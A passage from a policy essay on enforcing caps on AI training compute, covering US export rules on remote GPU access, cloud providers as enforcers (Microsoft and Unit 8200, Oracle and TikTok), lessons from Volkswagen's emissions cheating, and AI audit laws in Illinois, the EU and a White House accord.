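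The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services. That support suggests BIS didn't already have the authority. Congress hasn't passed the bill, though Lawler (2026) tried to attach it to other legislation in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. His text would cover even negligent access through a network connection.

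BIS also claims that an older rule has restricted some rentals since 2023. That rule requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in a covered country. BIS now says the phrase has always included a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing, and it advises exporters that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review is sceptical of this reading.

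### Knowing the customer's customers

Suppose a data center in Malaysia owns 4,096 H100s. A Chinese company rents 400 of them under its own name, and a start-up in Singapore rents 2,200. Whether the data center is over the threshold depends on the start-up:

- If it is independent and works for itself, only the 400 GPUs count. They have an aggregate TPP of 6.3 million, about half the threshold.
- If a Chinese group owns it through a holding company, all 2,600 GPUs count, for a total of 41.2 million.
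- If it is independent but trains models for a Chinese company, its GPUs may count as well. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS reads the words "to or for" in this way.

In the second case, the start-up also uses 54% of the data center, so the chip seller may have broken the older rule too.

In all three cases, the start-up would use the same GPUs, produce the same traffic and pay the same bill, so the technical data that Heim and colleagues want providers to analyse wouldn't distinguish them. The difference is in a shareholder register or a contract, so the rule depends on the data center asking about it.

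BIS pressures the data center through its suppliers. A seller that wants to show it had no "knowledge" must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data center can't or won't give enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. Sellers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one, according to the National Law Review (2026).

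This solves an old problem with knowledge-based rules, which reward companies for not asking. It does less to stop a customer that lies well. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that customers often share computing resources, that work may move between connected facilities, and that intermediaries may hide who receives the computing. If the start-up shows the data center a forged shareholder register, and the data center passes it on in good faith, the Chinese group gets its GPUs even though the seller has done what BIS expects.

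An earlier rule on exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires, among other conditions, that an independent laboratory test every shipment of chips before it leaves the United States. But the rule leaves the recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A single check before shipment could not cover those customers, because they change every month.

### Operators that the United States trusts more

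The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of smuggling especially high there. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

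In return for the exemption, the supplier has to send BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could help BIS build the inventory of chips that a compute cap would need. But they cover sales, so a supplier can file a complete and accurate report without knowing who will rent the chips.

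WilmerHale notes that the 12 million TPP control has no such exemption for data centers run by US companies. BIS thus seems to trust American operators to keep their chips more than it trusts them to choose their customers. That makes sense, because an American cloud company has no obvious reason to let its servers disappear but may have a good reason to rent them to a large Chinese customer.

According to National Law Review, the new control doesn't by its terms apply to chips installed in US data centers, because they haven't been exported. The rule therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia, though the company couldn't rent them in Malaysia unless someone obtained a licence. This difference is hard to explain. Perhaps BIS expects to monitor domestic providers more easily, or perhaps its legal powers don't cover chips that stay in the country.

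A company's headquarters is at best a rough guide to whether it is neutral. An American company has assets and managers within reach of American courts, but it may still gain from a breach. Super Micro is based in California, and prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders helped a customer deceive its own auditors.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft used its control over a cloud service against a government customer. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and within ten days the company announced a review with help from an outside law firm.

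On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but continued other work for Israel. Even if Unit 8200 had full authority over its own software on Azure, it could not use that authority to restore the subscriptions.

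The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages between staff. They didn't open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers that it won't. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking this promise. Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry used and where, but not that the files were phone calls. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company said then that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

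A compute cap would be easier for a provider to enforce than a ban on surveillance, because the amount of computing appears on the customer's bill. But if the law restricted only training and let a customer use any number of GPUs to serve users, the provider might need a tip from outside, as Microsoft did.

Microsoft's decision also came late. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Smith's message came 50 days after the article. If a provider took that long to act against a customer training on 4,096 H100s, the customer could complete about 70% of a run of 10^25 operations in the meantime. It could then take its latest snapshot of the model to another provider and finish there. An enforcer needs the authority to suspend a job while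 it investigates, and other providers need to know about the suspension.

### Oracle and TikTok

The United States made an outside operator part of the settlement over TikTok. A 2024 law required ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to give up control of the US business or face a ban. The law's supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence which videos they saw. A joint venture took over the US business in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest.

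Oracle stores TikTok's US user data in its cloud. As the venture's "trusted security partner", it also audits whether the venture keeps to the security terms agreed with the government. The venture is to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on US data inside Oracle's cloud. The settlement limits access to data and control over an algorithm rather than computing, but it uses the same method. It transfers administration of the systems that worried the US government from ByteDance's engineers to someone else.

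Even an outside host with complete control of the servers can't stop people who are allowed to read the data from passing it on. TikTok moved its US traffic to Oracle's servers in 2022 in an attempt to satisfy the US government. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok managers sometimes told employees to share data with ByteDance colleagues without going through the official channels.

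Oracle would gain little if ByteDance secretly obtained American data, but it could lose money by reporting a serious breach that its auditors found. Oracle is paid to host TikTok, and it warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that losing this business could reduce its revenue and profits. Reporting a breach could threaten both the hosting fees and the value of Oracle's 15% ownership stake. A cover-up would put Oracle's other government contracts at risk, and that risk may well outweigh the potential losses from reporting. Still, a regulator choosing an operator should ask what the operator would lose by reporting a breach, as well as what it would gain from one.

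### Four conditions for a neutral provider

A provider's report on whether a customer has kept to a limit is most reliable under four conditions. First, the provider gains nothing from a breach or from keeping quiet about one. Second, it alone controls the administrative layer, meaning the control plane, hypervisors, management controllers and billing records. Third, it can see enough to notice a breach. Fourth, it faces penalties large enough to matter if it fails to act. The table shows how each condition fails in three common situations.

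| Condition | The provider is also the developer | The provider depends on one customer | The provider colludes with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from a breach | It gets the forbidden model | It keeps its main source of income | It receives a payment or a share of the profit |
| Sole control of the administrative layer | The developer's staff have root | The customer can demand administrator access of its own | The provider changes the quota on request |
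| Sufficient visibility | It sees everything and chooses what to show | The customer can refuse monitoring | The provider stops looking or falsifies its records |
| Exposure to penalties | No second company has a reason to report | A regulator may hesitate to ruin the provider | Penalties matter only if an outsider finds out |

When the cloud provider is also the AI developer, its software controls give no more guarantee than they would on a cluster the firm ran for itself. Putting the cloud division and the AI laboratory in separate subsidiaries doesn't help much if both report to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover such companies too, so that a developer can't escape them by classifying its computing as internal use. This would at least produce records, but a regulator should treat them as self-reports and look for evidence that the company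 doesn't control.

Dependence on one customer is easy to overlook, because the two companies may have no common owners and a perfectly ordinary contract. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed before its stock-market launch that Microsoft had accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. The effect on incentives can be large. Suppose a provider earns 60% of its annual revenue from a customer that it discovers breaking the law. If it reports the breach, it loses that customer and a year's income from it. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the regulator finds out. A provider that cares only about money will then report the breach if

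0.1 × penalty > 0.6 × annual revenue

so the penalty would have to be more than six times its annual revenue, which would bankrupt most companies. If the customer brought in only 2% of revenue, a penalty of a fifth of annual revenue would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest a practical rule. A regulator could refuse to accept a provider as the enforcer for any customer that supplies more than a small share of its income. For the largest training runs this would be difficult, since few companies can build a cluster for one customer without coming to depend on it.

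Protecting customers' privacy can limit what a provider sees, since it can't tell what runs in an encrypted virtual machine. It still knows how many GPUs it has rented out, so when customers use encryption, a cap on the total number of GPUs is easier to enforce than a cap on training alone.

If the provider and the customer collude, all four conditions fail. Normally the regulator can compare the provider's billing records with the customer's invoices, and a lie by either company creates a mismatch. Companies that collude can make the records match, and they could then do everything the imaginary firm could do on its own cluster. The regulator would again need evidence from outsiders, who now include the banks that handle payments between the two companies.

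Requiring the firm to rent therefore means trusting the provider, which has root, instead of the firm. This is often an improvement, because a few dozen large providers are easier to supervise than every developer, and most have many customers and a reputation to lose. A regulator can also test them by setting up a front company with a hidden Chinese parent, trying to rent 800 H100s from each provider, and counting how many notice. Such a test would expose careless checks, but not a provider that screens strangers properly and makes an exception for one favoured customer.

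## Volkswagen's emissions software and the part played by law

A government can also leave the firm in charge of its own machines and rely on penalties to keep it honest. Car emissions are a well-documented example. Carmakers write the software that controls the engine during official emissions tests, and Volkswagen used that software to cheat. Regulators found out even though the company still controlled its code, and Volkswagen paid about $20 billion in the United States alone.

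Before a manufacturer can sell a model in the United States, it has to show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car stays within limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). The official test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its staff had realised they couldn't design a diesel that met the stricter American limit and would also sell well. They had software written that detected the test pattern, ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. A later version also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody steers during a laboratory test.

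### Road tests of three cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. According to CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that low-NOx diesels were feasible; it wasn't looking for fraud. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the contract at about $69,000.

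In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe putting portable measuring equipment in three cars and driving them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one of the three, car B, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official test in the state regulator's laboratory.

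| Car | NOx in the official laboratory test | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens. Car C mostly met the limit on the same routes, which made it hard to blame the equipment or Californian traffic for the results from A and B. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about these three cars.

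### From the road tests to the penalties

The ICCT gave the results to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board and alerted Volkswagen. Supervisors at Volkswagen decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical faults. In March 2015, staff at its subsidiary Audi told California's regulator that Audi's larger diesels didn't have the problem. The regulator approved new models with those engines the next day, although they also contained a defeat device.

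The regulators' best leverage was their power to refuse approval for the 2016 models. In August 2015, with that approval at risk, Volkswagen supervisors prepared a script for misleading the regulators at another meeting. One employee ignored it and told the Californian officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

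According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States had the software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists the main penalties:

- a criminal fine of $2.8 billion
- civil payments of $1.5 billion
- earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and their pollution

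That comes to about $34,000 per car. Volkswagen also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor, and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees.

### What the case supports

Outsiders discovered the breach by measuring the cars' on-road emissions, which Volkswagen's software couldn't hide. The settlement then required Volkswagen to run similar road tests with portable equipment, and the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its own checks. Regulators can therefore manage without tamper-proof software if they can measure the result themselves.

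The case gives less reason to rely on insiders. Engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Others raised concerns before a 2013 expansion of the software. No employee told US regulators until almost nine years after the first objections, when the road tests had already made the official story hard to maintain. Around that time, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, though the company later recovered many of them.

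The threat of penalties didn't prevent the breach either. Suppose Volkswagen expected to gain $1 billion from it (an invented figure). If getting caught costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about money will still cheat when it puts the chance of detection below 5%. Large penalties can even prolong a breach that has already begun. In April 2014, Volkswagen's task force explained to a supervisor how large the fines might be, and the company kept hiding the software. A law could counter this by sharply reducing the penalty for firms that confess early.

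American officials said the case would warn other companies. It may have, but a successful prosecution can't show how many other cheats were never caught.

### Whether AI computing has a comparable output

Cars emit exhaust on public roads, so the university didn't need Volkswagen's permission to measure it, and it could have tested almost any of the 590,000 cars in almost any year. A forbidden training run, however, happens once, inside a building the firm controls, and in the earlier example it is over after 71 days. To measure it, someone would have to install a power meter or network tap before it begins.

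The size of a breach also affects how easily it can be detected. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit by so much that even an instrument with a 50% error would have shown it. The firm that added 1,024 hidden GPUs to its declared cluster exceeded the legal threshold by only 17%. Even in the best case described earlier, a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 6% of capacity.

The finished model is also an output. If the firm sells access to it, anyone can test it, and surprisingly strong results would be a reason to investigate. But a model's ability is a poor measure of how many operations were used to train it, because better methods and data can produce the same ability with fewer operations. If the firm keeps the model for internal use, outsiders can't test it.

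Volkswagen's cheating did its harm gradually, so stopping it late still prevented part of the harm. The EPA approved repairs for many of the cars, and the settlements included nearly $3 billion to offset environmental damage. Whether late discovery would also help with a compute cap depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to slow competition between companies, a heavy fine a year later removes much of the reward for cheating. If it is meant to prevent a single very dangerous model, the fine may come after the damage. Volkswagen held off the regulators for about 18 months after the road-test results, long enough to complete the imaginary firm's forbidden run seven times. A court can order the firm to delete the model, but it can't easily confirm that no copy remains.

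### What auditors of AI developers may inspect

Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks on AI developers, though none of the measures below caps computing. Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

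The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which are mainly to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on new models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description fits safety procedures better than it fits computing. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, which could include job records, but the clause doesn't mention computing records or an inventory of machines. The developer can also make her read the materials on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes, so she might be unable to compare them later with a chipmaker's sales records.

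Whether the act covers a developer depends on how many operations it used, which the developer counts itself. A developer that leaves out hidden servers could keep its count below 10^26 and never hire an auditor.

The auditor's independence also has limits. She and the developer aren't allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and her fee can't depend on her findings. But the developer chooses and pays her, and she may hope to be hired again next year. A rule against auditors who earn much of their income from one developer would reduce this problem, as it would for cloud providers.

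The EU relies on officials instead of hired auditors. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, which must state the amount of computing used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The Commission can also evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code to do so. Testing a model gives the Commission evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's records, but the figure for the computing used in training still comes from the developer. The provisions on these models don't expressly allow the Commission to enter a data center and count the servers.

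The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

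The accord's outside auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies will set standards among themselves. The quoted terms give the auditor no right to particular records.

| | Illinois | EU | White House accord |
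|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | The Commission or experts it appoints | An auditor or evaluator working with the company |
| What they may inspect | Materials reasonably necessary to audit the safety plan and reports | Documents, the model and its source code | Nothing specified beyond the purpose of the assessment |
| Where evidence on computing comes from | The developer | The developer, unless other sources are available | The company |
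| Maximum penalty for false information | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### False records and the people who know about them

Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its safety plan, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalties are small for companies of this size. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for the imaginary firm's forbidden run would cost about $14 million. A maximum fine of $1 million would add 7% to that cost, and only if the regulator discovered the lie. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

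A firm could face penalties beyond the Illinois fine, because the act leaves other laws in force. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and only part of the conspiracy charge concerned clean-air law. A firm that forged scheduler logs for a government investigation might face similar charges under general criminal law.

Such charges depend on someone finding the forgery, so it matters which employees can report it safely. In Illinois, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the definition covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably excludes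 an engineer who patches the scheduler or a technician who installs 128 undeclared servers, although the state's general whistleblower law may still protect them. The EU's whistleblower rules are broader, since they also protect contractors and suppliers' staff who report breaches of the AI Act.

At Volkswagen, the engineers' objections went to supervisors who already knew about the software or later approved it. Another internal channel would have helped only if it led to someone outside that group. For a compute cap, the more useful protection is therefore a right for anyone who administers, installs or pays for the machines to go straight to the regulator. The law could also offer a reward, since coming forward may end a witness's career.

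### At home and between rival states

There is a good argument that law is enough within one country. A government can search a data center, seize its servers, question staff under oath, and demand records from the power company, the chip supplier and the bank. A firm that trains past the limit has to keep tens or hundreds of people quiet for years, and any one of them could expose it by talking to the regulator. Governments already rely largely on companies' own accounts to collect taxes, backed by audits, other people's records and criminal penalties, and nobody expects accounting software to make tax fraud impossible.

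This argument assumes a stronger law than any of the three measures above. The law would have to set an actual cap, impose penalties that exceed the value of a forbidden model, and provide inspectors who can count machines without relying on the firm's inventory. Even then, the government would have to accept that it might discover some breaches late.

Most of these legal tools are missing between rival states. When the Justice Department announced the Volkswagen charges, it believed that five of the six people it had indicted were in Germany. It had arrested the sixth, who was visiting Miami. Germany is an ally and was helping with the investigation. A rival government that had secretly ordered a training run would have no reason to hand over the engineers or let foreign police seize the servers, and it could treat an employee who told the other state as a spy. It could also choose the auditor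 and write the records that the auditor saw.

The other state could still punish a breach by leaving the treaty, imposing sanctions or starting a forbidden run of its own. Those threats might deter a government that expected to be caught early, but they would do much less to deter one that expected to finish first and gain a lasting military advantage. Rivals therefore have to agree on inspections and outside measurements before a treaty takes effect, because neither can send its police to collect the evidence afterwards.
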